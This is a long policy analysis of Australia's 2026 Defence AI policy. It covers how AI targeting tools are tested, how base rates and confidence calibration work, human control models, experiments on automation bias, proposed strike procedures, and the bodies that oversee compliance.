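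Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be too high. If 1,000 vehicles pass the drone, 20 of them military, and the tool misclassifies 1 per cent of each kind, it will mark about 20 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. About a third of the marked vehicles will then be civilian. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to a vehicle once it is marked. A risk scale would require someone to decide whether it is tolerable before the test.

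### Why a result lapses

The calculation assumes one model with one failure rate in one mix of conditions. Retraining produces a different model, whose failure rate may be higher or lower and cannot be determined from the 299 earlier trials. The US manual warns that even training runs with identical inputs can produce different models. Even for an unchanged model, the result may not hold in a new region or against a new kind of camouflage, because the trials sampled only the old conditions.

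Some retesting takes only minutes, because engineers can rerun a retrained model on recorded images. But developers who know the images may tune the model to them. To address this, the US manual calls for an independent dataset that testers keep from the developers. This dataset shares no examples with the training, validation or ordinary test data, and it includes examples unlike anything in the training data, to show how the model performs when conditions change. The manual also calls for the dataset to grow over time.

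Live trials are much more expensive to repeat. Four terrains, two levels of light and three kinds of weather make 24 combinations, and 299 trials of each come to 7,176. If the supplier updated the model every fortnight, repeating them all each time would take 186,576 trials a year. Statisticians can reduce the number by using results from one condition to inform estimates for another, but flying tens of thousands of drone sorties to check software updates would still be impractical, so Defence will have to combine recorded images, simulation and a small number of flights.

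A thousand successes in a simulated forest show only that the tool works in that simulation. Defence's industry annex states that synthetic environments cannot completely replace physical ones. It also requires model developers to declare their assumptions, the range in which the model is valid and its confidence levels.

The US manual requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue during operations. The Defence policy calls for ongoing assurance but does not tie it to model updates.

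### Ranges and sandboxes

In the August 2026 podcast interview, Defence officials described how they contain systems that are not yet cleared for use. According to Veñegas's summary for Defence Connect, experimental systems run on ranges with physical limiters. Enterprise systems stay behind firewalls in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) until "rigorous vetting" confirms that they are fit for operational use. The summary does not define a physical limiter, but it might be a mechanical stop that prevents a gun from turning towards spectators.

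These are sensible precautions that don't depend on anyone understanding the AI. A steel stop works regardless of the model's output. The precautions also roughly match the Army Research Centre's division between battlefield and office systems. But containment only limits the harm a system can do during a test. Someone still has to measure how often the system fails and decide whether that is acceptable. The officials' account includes no pass mark and does not identify who does the vetting.

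Containment can also make tests less realistic. A drone tested on a range doesn't encounter refugees on the road, and a chatbot tested in a sandbox may not be used by tired staff with a deadline, so some of the evidence no longer applies once the system leaves containment. Defence could reduce this problem by running a new tool alongside the existing process for a few months, without anyone acting on its output, and comparing the results. This would be easy for the brake scheduler. For the vehicle tool, Defence would need to record what the tool marked on real missions while analysts worked without it.

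The pace of AI development puts pressure on Defence's risk controls and testing. Veñegas reports that the leading AI companies release new capabilities weekly, and that Defence tests faster than it used to but must still move more slowly than pure research.

### Published methods and the people to use them

The Australian Department of Defence appears to have published no AI test standard that sets pass marks or minimum numbers of trials. In its July 2026 annex, Defence acknowledges that advanced technologies are a "conundrum" for traditional testing. It plans to develop its Test and Evaluation Manual further, but to standardise test activities in general rather than for AI specifically. Defence also wants testing to help it field equipment sooner, which will sometimes conflict with running more trials.

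The most detailed Australian method for military AI is still the one Devitt and colleagues published in 2020, which is not official policy. Its checklist covers the military context, the decisions the AI supports and the techniques for verifying it. Its risk matrix lists an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each ethical issue. However, the matrix records the risk to the *project's objectives* if the team ignores the issue, not the risk to someone such as a lorry driver. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* applied the method to a tactical command system that integrates several autonomous functions. Because the system was only envisioned, the exercise could identify ethical risks but could not measure an error rate.

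The Digital Transformation Agency adopted a technical standard for civilian agencies' use of AI on 31 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government's use of artificial intelligence*. The standard covers AI that agencies build or buy. Mallesons' *Australian Government gets AI ready* reports that it requires audit logs throughout the life cycle and continuing monitoring, and suggests AI test engineers as one of the roles agencies could create. The Defence policy came out about eight months later and does not list the standard among its related government documents.

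Defence could also draw on American guidance for testing during development, including the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its separate guidebook on autonomous systems, completed in September 2025. Australian Defence could not simply adopt American results because, as the annex notes, the three AUKUS countries have different testing and certification requirements.

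Defence acknowledges in the annex that its own testing expertise is not sufficient for its needs. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported the same problem at the Pentagon, whose independent testing office lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI.

Staff cuts since May 2025 have limited the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight, according to a Government Accountability Office review reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The GAO, which audits federal bodies for Congress, examined the office from January to June 2026. The affected oversight included weapons on a fast-track route into service, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to monitor more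 of them, Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. American manufacturers make many of the ADF's aircraft, so weaker testing in the United States may leave Australia with less evidence about the equipment it buys.

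## Human judgement when AI recommends a target

Even a well-tested targeting tool will sometimes mark a civilian lorry as a military one, and Defence then relies on a person to notice the error. How much judgement that person really exercises depends on how much time they have, what they can check and how readily they trust the tool's output. The policy addresses this mainly in its clause on control models, which describe how people control an AI system and how it works with other machines.

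### The control models

The Department of Defence gives examples of control models but does not define them, so this table uses their ordinary meanings. In the table, the invented vehicle-recognition tool is connected to an armed drone.

| Control model | How it might work | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An analyst approves each target before the drone attacks | No attack |
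| Human on the loop | The drone attacks vehicles that the tool marks, while a supervisor watches and can stop it | The attack goes ahead |
| Human-machine teaming | The tool searches a wide area, and an analyst examines the vehicles it cannot classify | Depends on how they divide the work |
| Machine-machine teaming | A surveillance drone passes a vehicle's position to the armed drone | Depends on whether anyone has to approve the attack |

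The policy puts the first two models in one category, "Direct Human Oversight and Supervision Models", although if the person is inattentive, an attack is prevented under one and goes ahead under the other. The two kinds of teaming describe how work is divided but do not specify who authorises force, so an officer who records that a weapon uses machine-machine teaming would still have to specify what control people have over it.

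The Accountable Officer must ensure that a suitable model is applied, in light of the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations. The policy does not require a human in the loop for any use, including weapons. This flexibility makes sense because the crew of a ship under attack by many missiles may not have time to approve each interception. But the policy does not list any uses for which supervision alone would be inadequate.

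Defence officials describe a stricter approach. According to Veñegas, they said in the August 2026 podcast interview that AI would rank options by strategic usefulness and trace each one back to its source data, while commanders would make the final decision. This account of Defence's intentions is reassuring, but Defence could change its approach without breaching the policy.

Commanders also have less control over the final decision if they have no influence over the options. Assaad and colleagues warn that AI may alter the "choice architecture" of military decisions, including which options people see and how quickly they must choose. A commander who receives a ranked list of six vehicles to attack may not consider waiting an hour instead. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that corrupt or outdated data can lead to attacks on the wrong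 target even when a person remains formally in control.

### The rules for every attack

Under every control model, the people who plan or decide on an attack must follow three rules of international humanitarian law. One of these, the rule of distinction, allows them to attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

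Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be excessive.

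A recognition tool can help with distinction by estimating whether a lorry is military. It cannot settle proportionality, because the advantage of destroying the lorry depends on the commander's plan and the harm depends on who is nearby. Time matters most for precautions, since a commander with 90 seconds can feasibly check less than one with an hour. But a commander with little time still may not ignore a doubt about whether someone is a civilian.

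Turillazzi traces the legal need for informed human judgement in targeting to Article 36, but for someone deciding on an attack, it comes from the three rules above.

### Ninety seconds to decide

The Cove's article on targeting describes a commander who must apply these rules very quickly. According to the site's profile page, *Matthew Jefferies*, its author is an army major with 25 years of service and deployments to Afghanistan and the Middle East.

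Jefferies describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The commander's legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The target is one of seven on a list that the coalition headquarters has worked on since the previous shift. An allied intelligence cell has studied the target's pattern of life for 16 hours, but the commander has never met anyone in the cell. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, asks the ally's intelligence staff an improvised question, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but Jefferies considers this lucky because the commander had to invent the procedure on the spot.

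The policy settles some of this. It covers the ally's model because Defence is using it. The commander must comply with Australian law whatever the ally permits, and cannot pass accountability to the model. An Australian official should also have documented the tool's limitations, ensured a suitable control model was in place and had the commander trained. If nobody did this before the deployment, Defence had already breached its own policy when the recommendation arrived.

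The policy leaves the practical questions to doctrine. It does not specify how much checking is enough, whether the commander may rely on the allied cell's 16 hours of work, what score is too low, or what to do when time runs out. Jefferies considers two ADF publications, *ADF-I-3 Targeting* and *ADF-I-0 Law of Armed Conflict*, the natural places for the answers. In its published doctrine, Australia has also not chosen between its allies' different formulas for human control.

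The most useful addition would be a default of not striking if the commander cannot complete the required checks in time. Jefferies ends the article by reminding readers that they can say no, but a junior commander will find that easier if doctrine supports it. Defence could also have people start checking earlier. The target had been on the list since the previous shift, so the commander and the legal officer could have examined the ally's evidence and the likely civilian harm hours before, then used the 90 seconds only to check whether anything had changed.

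### The case for speed

Commanders sometimes have good reasons to hurry. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, and the people it is aimed at can die if commanders delay. AI can also save a great deal of labour. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used 20 people and the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

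In an earlier essay for The Cove, *The 90-Second War*, Jefferies argues that Australian forces that cannot work at their allies' tempo will slow the coalition down and lose "meaningful sovereignty", even if they keep their legal authority. On this view, a person who has to approve every action becomes a bottleneck, and commanders are already moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

The essay's figures are weaker than its argument. Jefferies acknowledges in a note that the 90-second decision loop is an analysts' projection that the Pentagon has not publicly validated. Jefferies also says that humans had under 48 seconds to review each target in the opening phase of the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran. That figure matches 12 hours divided by about 900 strikes, which assumes that one team reviewed all the targets in sequence. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had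 16 minutes for each target, and planners could have reviewed some targets before the war began.

A force can therefore strike many targets quickly and still give each decision more time, provided it has enough reviewers. But the extra reviewers use up some of the labour that AI saves. Defence hopes AI will bring "faster and better informed decisions", but it may sometimes have to give up some speed to make decisions better informed.

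### Why a score needs context

Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. A classifier is right 94 per cent of the time about the targets and 94 per cent of the time about everything else. It will flag 47 of the 50 targets and 6 per cent of the other 950 objects, which is 57. The share of its flags that are correct is:

47 ÷ (47 + 57) ≈ 0.45

So the classifier is right about 940 of the 1,000 objects, yet more than half of the objects it flags are not lawful targets, because targets are rare, as in the earlier vehicle tool calculation. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, the same classifier would flag 470 of them and 30 others, and 94 per cent of its flags would be correct. A commander therefore needs to know whether the drone was over an armoured column, where lawful targets are common, or a market town, where they are rare.

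The 0.94 in Jefferies's scenario is a confidence score, a number that a model attaches to a single output. It differs from the classifier's 94 per cent, which describes the classifier's record over many objects. A score of 0.94 is well calibrated if about 94 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. Many models are poorly calibrated. If testers checked 200 vehicles that a tool had labelled military with a score of about 0.94, and only 150 were military, the tool would have been right 75 per cent of the time at that score.

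A well-calibrated score can also become unreliable when the surroundings change. Suppose testers calibrated the score on a set of images, half of which showed targets. A score of 0.94 then means odds of 47 to 3 that an object is a target. In the drone's area, other objects outnumber targets by 19 to 1, so the odds become 47 to 57 (3 × 19), a probability of about 45 per cent again. This assumes that targets and other objects look the same as they did in the test images.

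The commander also has to know what the score measures. It could be the model's confidence that a vehicle is of a certain type, that a face matches a photograph, or that someone's movements resemble those of earlier targets. Jefferies doesn't specify which. None of these scores would indicate how many civilians are nearby.

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose an analyst examines the 104 flagged objects, is also right 94 per cent of the time, and makes errors independently of the classifier. The analyst would confirm about 44 of the targets and three or four of the other objects, so about 93 per cent of the confirmed objects would be lawful targets. An analyst who tends to accept the classifier's answer would help much less.

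### How readily people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. Recent experiments with simulated military decisions have produced quite different results.

The most worrying findings come from two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions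 were random, and it had told participants that it could make mistakes.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for initial answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect among trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. In research funded by the Australian Army, 54 cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues and decided whether to shoot people who appeared in 20-second video clips. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how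 often the cadets decided correctly. The researchers then darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets, and the labels again made no significant difference.

This result also weakens the hope that AI labels will protect civilians. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated that, in one set of clear clips, cadets had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle. The chance fell to 32 per cent when the person held an oddly shaped camera, and correct labels did not significantly help. But the researchers caution that the clips were repetitive and lacked urgency, and that many cadets stopped trusting the labels after noticing a mistake. With so few participants, the experiments could also have missed a moderate effect.

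In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent. Both groups switched most often when the advice came from an AI that had supposedly been tested extensively.

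The cadets' lower switching rate is encouraging, but switching does not always show bias, since someone who gives up a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' restraint, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

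People may rely on AI mainly when they cannot check it, which would fit all these results. The Australian cadets could usually see the rifle or camera themselves, whereas participants in the drone simulations had only their memory of an image shown briefly. In the first of those simulations, people who reversed their answer had started out less confident than people who kept it (49 against 66 on a scale of 100). An older experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), also fits this pattern. When participants had to pick out a terrorist, 35 per cent chose the person an AI had supposedly named, but almost nobody chose that person without that information.

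Jefferies's commander is more like the people in the drone simulations, because an allied cell built the case from material the commander has not seen. The percentages themselves do not apply to this commander, because none of these experiments tested experienced commanders with legal advice and real lives at stake.

More accurate tools may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors from this bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has confirmed 500 correct recommendations has had little practice at spotting a wrong one.

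People can also die when users distrust a system too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Users therefore need to learn when to trust a tool as well as when to doubt it.

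Evidence from real operations is disputed. Jefferies recounts reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that such systems replace human analysis. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds are probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the crucial human decision was setting the confidence threshold, long before anyone looked at a particular target. Under the Australian policy, the Accountable Officer would have to document such a threshold as a control, but the policy does not specify who may set it.

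### Proposed remedies

Jefferies wants Defence to publish a matrix of standards for targeting with AI. It would set a separate standard for each of the 45 combinations of five targeting phases (from surveillance to assessing the effects of a strike), three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for AI (supporting a decision, recommending an action, or recommending and executing it).

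Jefferies leaves the content of the standards to Defence. To write them, Defence would have to decide in peacetime whether AI may ever both recommend and execute a time-sensitive strike. Some cases would fall between categories, such as the target in the scenario, which is on a "dynamic" list but has a 90-second deadline. Defence could apply the stricter standard whenever two might apply.

In the meantime, The Cove's article suggests five procedures that units could try:

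- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Someone flags recommendations that rely on suspect or allied data or a recently updated model. The strike can still go ahead, but the unit must document it differently and may have to review it.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
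- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- The unit reviews AI-derived strikes afterwards and records the model, the score and the checks.

The legal officer's question about independent evidence is the most valuable part, because a second check adds little without such evidence. But five questions in 30 seconds leave only six seconds to ask and answer each one, so the officer would need to ask most of them before the 30 seconds begin.

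Reading out the score is more doubtful. A high number could make the recommendation more persuasive without anyone having checked it, much as the West Point cadets switched most often when the AI was described as well tested. The operator could give more information by reading out how often outputs with that score were correct in similar conditions.

The second approver should examine the evidence before learning what the AI recommended. This may not be enough, because participants in the drone and aircraft experiments also gave their own answer first, and many still changed it. The approver therefore also needs different evidence, such as data from another sensor, and the authority to stop the strike.

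Jefferies also proposes teaching officers about AI-derived targeting when they enter the forces and again at staff college. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding AI-assisted decisions to ADF training. The exercises should include some convincing but wrong recommendations, so that users practise rejecting them.

Turillazzi is more concerned with crises between states than with individual strikes. Australia's defence strategy is to deter adversaries by convincing them that an attack would fail, and fast surveillance and decisions help with this. But in a crisis, the same speed can be dangerous. For example, early signs of missile activity near Taiwan could set off alerts across allied networks, and leaders might raise their forces' readiness before they had a complete picture or diplomats had time to respond.

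In *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (The Strategist, 2026), Turillazzi proposes points at which a system must wait for human review before anyone acts on its recommendation. Turillazzi's longer policy brief describes a "slow mode" that would require stronger evidence and make uncertainty visible. The brief cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was probably false and did not escalate.

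A pause suits decisions about readiness, which can often wait, but it could be fatal for a ship with a missile approaching. Defence would have to decide who can turn the slow mode on and off. Reviewers would also need a way to get new information during the pause, or they would only have more time to look at the same information.

Turillazzi's second proposal is auditable decision support, which would record details such as the model version and the assumptions behind each important output. An audit can reveal that a unit approves everything the tool recommends, although it comes too late to prevent a mistaken strike. Turillazzi warns that Defence needs enough technical experts of its own for such audits to be meaningful.

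The third proposal is for Australia to declare which decisions it will not automate. Turillazzi's main reason is that rivals may otherwise assume the worst. A Chinese naval commander cannot easily tell whether Australian undersea surveillance is meant for conventional defence or for tracking nuclear-armed submarines. Turillazzi notes that the United States and China have already affirmed that people will make the final decisions about using nuclear weapons.

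A narrow Australian declaration could be useful, even though other countries would find it hard to verify and Defence would lose some flexibility. Defence could promise that a person will approve every attack that might harm civilians, with an exception for defence against incoming missiles. That would turn its officials' assurance that a person has the final say into a public commitment.

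## Who checks compliance, and what has been published to carry the policy out

Within Defence, the Defence AI Centre is responsible for checking that units carry out the policy's duties. The policy also names several outside parliamentary committees and independent officials who oversee Defence in general, but none of them has the specific job of checking whether Defence follows the AI policy.

### The Defence AI Centre

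Defence set up the Defence AI Centre in July 2024 to coordinate and speed up its adoption of AI, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*. iTnews' *Defence's AI Centre hunts value in 1 billion unstructured documents* puts the date at the end of 2024, perhaps because the Centre took some months to start work. The Centre is part of Defence's data division and was launched by Paul Robards, the chief data integration officer. A Defence Data and Artificial Intelligence Board governs Defence's data and AI capabilities, including the Centre's results.

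iTnews reported that the Centre had a dozen full-time staff in mid-2025. It may have grown since, but it is not designed to need many people. Under a "hub and spoke" model, it coordinates and advises while other parts of Defence develop and run their own AI.

A staff of that size could not check every system itself. Suppose Defence ran 200 AI systems, an invented figure, and the Centre spent ten working days a year on each. That would take 2,000 days, or about nine people working full time, and leave three people for the Centre's other work. Most of the checking therefore has to happen in the spokes, where the quality will vary. Robards told the same conference that some divisions were doing "fantastic things" with AI while others had little activity. The divisions that know least about AI have the fewest people able to check their systems, even though they need the most checking.

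The policy is also unclear about how much checking the Centre has to do. The Department of Defence says the Centre's functions include "developing mechanisms to monitor and assure compliance". Read strictly, this requires the Centre only to design the checks, and someone else could carry them out. The policy gives the Centre no power to demand an Accountable Officer's records or to halt a project, and it doesn't specify whom the Centre should tell about a breach. Defence may have settled these points in internal instructions. If it hasn't, the Centre depends on the cooperation of officers who are mostly senior to its staff.

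### Promoting AI and policing it

Defence "governs, manages and accelerates" its use of AI through the Centre, so the same dozen people encourage units to adopt AI and help decide whether they have done so properly. The Department of Finance prefers civilian agencies to separate the two jobs.

The worry is mainly about incentives. A unit that adopts a useful tool gives the Centre a success to report, but few people will notice if the Centre persuades a unit to wait six months for better test results. The Australian Public Service Commission's account of the Centre's first year fits this pattern, describing workforce savings, faster decisions and new training but no project that the Centre delayed or turned down. This is weak evidence, because the page exists to publicise good uses of AI, but a small office gets credit for results like these.

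There is a reasonable case for keeping the jobs together. Few people in Defence understand both AI and military work, and splitting a dozen of them between two offices would leave both offices short of expertise. Project teams are more likely to show their problems to someone who can help fix them than to an inspector. Under the hub-and-spoke model, the Centre does not own most of the systems, so it has less at stake in any one system than the officer who has to deliver it on time.

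These advantages probably outweigh the conflict for a rostering tool. They are less persuasive for software that proposes targets, because a lenient check could lead to deaths and secrecy would make the leniency hard to discover. Defence could keep the Centre's advisory role and have someone else test compliance for high-risk systems. Federal law already requires the department to have an audit committee, which could ask internal auditors to examine a sample of systems each year. If Defence's Chief AI Officer took over promoting AI, the Centre could concentrate on compliance.

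Robards treated the Centre's responsibilities as unsettled in mid-2025, when he asked whether one part of Defence should be responsible for everything from enabling functions to AI in military platforms. The policy, which followed nine months later, called the Centre a "central hub of expertise" but did not settle the question.

### The outside bodies

The policy lists the external bodies and cites work on AI by two of them. All of these bodies get their powers from statutes and parliamentary rules, so Defence could not reduce those powers by changing its policy.

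| Body | What it can compel | Work on AI that the policy cites |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade | Witnesses and documents | Inquiries into Defence's annual reports for 2022–23 and 2023–24 |
| Senate committees on foreign affairs, defence and trade | Witnesses and documents | None |
| Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Witnesses and documents, except operationally sensitive information | None |
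| Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Documents, sworn evidence and entry to agencies' premises | A preliminary inquiry in 2024 into intelligence agencies' use of AI |
| Independent National Security Legislation Monitor | Documents and sworn evidence | None |
| Auditor-General | Documents, sworn evidence and entry to government premises | None |

The joint standing committee has come closest to examining military AI. Its inquiry into the 2022–23 annual report considered AI and autonomous weapons, and the next one made uncrewed systems, AI and their integration into the armed forces a key theme. But the committee can examine only matters that a minister or a house of parliament refers to it, or that arise from the annual reports Defence writes. If Defence included a page each year on compliance with the AI policy, the committee could open an inquiry without waiting for a referral.

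Senators have more freedom, because at estimates hearings, normally held three times a year, they can question officials about anything the department spends money on. They may not learn much, since governments often refuse sensitive information by claiming public interest immunity, and committees seldom challenge the refusal. Before the hearings in mid-2026, Hellyer and Shoebridge (2026), in *Defence Senate Estimates 2026*, published 13 sets of questions for "traditionally reluctant" officials and warned against accepting answers that merely repeat published policy. On AI, the hardest questions to deflect would be those that require a number, such as how many systems Defence uses, how many have a current Accountable Officer, and how many incident reviews it has held.

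The Inspector-General has the strongest powers, but in Defence they normally apply only to the intelligence agencies. An inspector could demand the records of an imagery model at the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation, but the same model in an army targeting cell would usually be outside the office's remit. The 2024 inquiry was only preliminary, meant to help the Inspector-General decide whether a full inquiry was needed. The intelligence committee examines the same agencies' administration and spending, but the law bars it from reviewing particular operations.

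The legislation monitor is the least relevant body on the list because it reviews counter-terrorism and national security laws, and the AI policy is not a law. It would be more relevant if Parliament put some of the policy's duties into a security statute.

Two bodies that the policy omits may be more useful. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, a statutory officer outside the chain of command, investigates failures of military justice and ran the inquiry into alleged war crimes by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. That office would be an obvious choice to investigate an unlawful strike involving AI. The other is Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (JCPAA). In announcing a hearing for 29 April 2026, the committee said its interests included the growing use of AI across the public service, and listed Defence as a witness for a session on the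 control of IT systems (JCPAA, 2026).

### What the Auditor-General has found, and what comes next

The Auditor-General is probably the outsider best placed to check compliance, because auditors routinely compare a department's conduct with its own policies. But the Auditor-General can't force Defence to accept a recommendation, and the Attorney-General can keep sensitive findings out of a public report, as he did in 2018 with parts of an audit of the army's Hawkei armoured vehicles.

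The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), led by the Auditor-General, grades its conclusions on a four-step scale: unqualified, largely positive, partly positive and adverse. From 2021–22 to 2025–26, its performance audits included bodies in the Defence portfolio 21 times. According to the ANAO, none of the conclusions was unqualified, six were largely positive, 14 were partly positive and one was adverse. The auditors therefore usually found substantial faults. These figures cover the whole portfolio, including bodies such as ASD and Defence Housing Australia, and not just the department.

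The ANAO reports that its recent work has highlighted continuing risks in Defence's record keeping, information management and assurance. The AI policy relies heavily on records, and a department that struggles to keep complete files on a ship purchase may also struggle to keep them on an AI model that changes every fortnight. The ANAO also warns that the pace of Defence's reforms increases the risk that governance and records will lag behind. Those reforms are changing who the Accountable Officers are.

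An audit of the Australian Taxation Office gives some idea of what an AI audit of Defence would involve. According to the ANAO, the audit's purpose was to tell Parliament whether the tax office had effective arrangements to support its adoption of AI. IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals* reports that the arrangements were only "partly effective", although the office had 43 AI models in production. Wilson's (2025) *ANAO releases audit report into ATO's arrangements for AI* reports that the audit made seven recommendations.

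The law firm Mallesons' *AI governance in government* explains that the auditors chose to audit the tax office first because it used both public generative AI and models it had built itself. They planned to begin with governance while they built up the skills for more technical audits. A similar audit of Defence could therefore check whether each system had an Accountable Officer and a record of its risks, but it might not be able to establish whether 299 trials of a vehicle-recognition tool were independent.

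Mallesons also cites an ANAO survey of 56 government bodies that used AI in 2023–24. Of these, 36 had a policy on governing AI, but only 15 had one on assurance, the checks that show whether the governance works. Defence now has a governance policy. Whether it will also have one on assurance depends on the mechanisms the Centre develops.

Auditors would also find it hard to judge compliance with Defence's policy. They can easily check whether the required handover record exists, but it would be much harder to find a breach of the duty to apply "proportionate" controls. The policy sets no risk levels, so almost any amount of testing might be proportionate.

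No audit of AI in Defence appears in the ANAO's work program as it stood in late November 2026. Some planned work comes close:

- An audit of the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, is in progress.
- The office may audit Defence's purchase of certain autonomous maritime systems in 2026–27.
- It may also audit how ready agencies are to use AI in core processes. The ANAO's *Readiness for artificial intelligence to support core processes* gives governance, human resources and fraud detection as examples, so this audit would concern office work even if it included Defence.

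The Ghost Bat audit covers the aircraft's development and delivery, and may or may not consider who is responsible for its software. Another audit of Defence's capability investments is due in March 2027. It will examine the cost, scope and schedule of major projects, according to The Strategist's *Australia’s national auditor moves to keep Defence acquisition accountable*. A project could do well on all three without having a documented control model.

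The ANAO has meanwhile turned to other civilian uses of AI. It has published an audit of AI and the integrity of Medicare benefits and is preparing one on automated decisions at Centrelink, the welfare agency. The Auditor-General has full discretion over the audit program and could add an audit of Defence's use of AI at any time. 2027–28 would be a sensible time, because the policy will have been in force for over a year and some systems will have passed from one Accountable Officer to the next.

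### The criticism that the policy is thin

The main public criticism appeared in The Conversation on 25 March 2026, days after the policy's release. The article calls the policy "thin on implementation, compliance, monitoring, resourcing, or reporting" and likens it to a statement of intent. It notes that the policy does not explain how its requirements will be carried out by the army, navy, air force or the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, which turns new technology into military equipment. The policy also leaves open whether guidance will follow and whether it will be public.

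Three months earlier, ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) had made a similar criticism, urging Defence, the ADF and industry to find the gaps in Australia's approach to autonomous systems and to make sure that new policy on them worked in practice. But ASPI did so because it feared that Australia would be slow to exploit these systems, while The Conversation was concerned with governing them.

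Defence can reasonably publish the principles first and put the detail in documents that are easier to change, because a policy that covers both missiles and payroll has to be general, and detailed rules would date quickly. The policy takes this approach by committing Defence to "adjusting and strengthening existing governance and controls" and to setting up new mechanisms only as needed. Some of the detail should also stay secret, such as the conditions in which a targeting tool fails.

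Defence had produced some of the missing detail before March. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's page, which dates from when the policy was still a draft, the Centre supported a Defence AI Playbook, an AI Register, an AI Standards Profile, training for users, and training for senior leaders in the accountable officer's role. The register matters most because the Centre needs to know which systems exist in order to monitor compliance, but the policy does not require one.

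The Conversation's criticism of the document was right, but the same criticism of Defence's internal work would have been too harsh. Still, having a register does not show that it is complete or that anyone uses it. Civilian agencies send their registers to the Digital Transformation Agency, which can ask why an entry is missing, while Defence's policy does not provide for anyone outside Defence to read its register. The Commission also mentions a draft Defence AI Strategy, but Defence's public page on AI lists only the policy, with no strategy, playbook or implementation plan.

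### What has happened since March 2026

The government has been more specific about spending than about governance. The National Defence Strategy of April 2026 and its accompanying investment program allocate A$425 billion to military capability over the decade, A$53 billion more than before, according to the ANAO. There is no single figure for AI because Defence mostly buys it as part of other purchases. In The Strategist, Turillazzi names the parts of the program most likely to include AI: space and cyber (up to A$38 billion), command and control (up to A$19 billion) and uncrewed systems (up to A$15 billion). The Accelerator can spend up to A$4.3 billion by 2035–36.

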